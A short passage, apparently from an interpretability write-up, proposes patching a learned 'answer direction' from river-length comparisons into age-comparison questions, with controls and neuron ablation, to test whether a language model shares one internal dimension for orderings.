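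A direct test would be to find the answer direction for questions such as which of two rivers is longer, then patch it into questions about which of two people is older. If the two orderings share a dimension, a patch from a prompt in which the first river is longer should make the model name the first person, even when the second is older. The answers should be names, because a direction for "yes" could transfer between any two yes-or-no questions. Some questions should be about who is younger, to check that the patch transfers the result of the comparison and not just whether to give the first or second name. Researchers could also remove the neurons that compare numbers and see whether the model can still compare lengths and ages.
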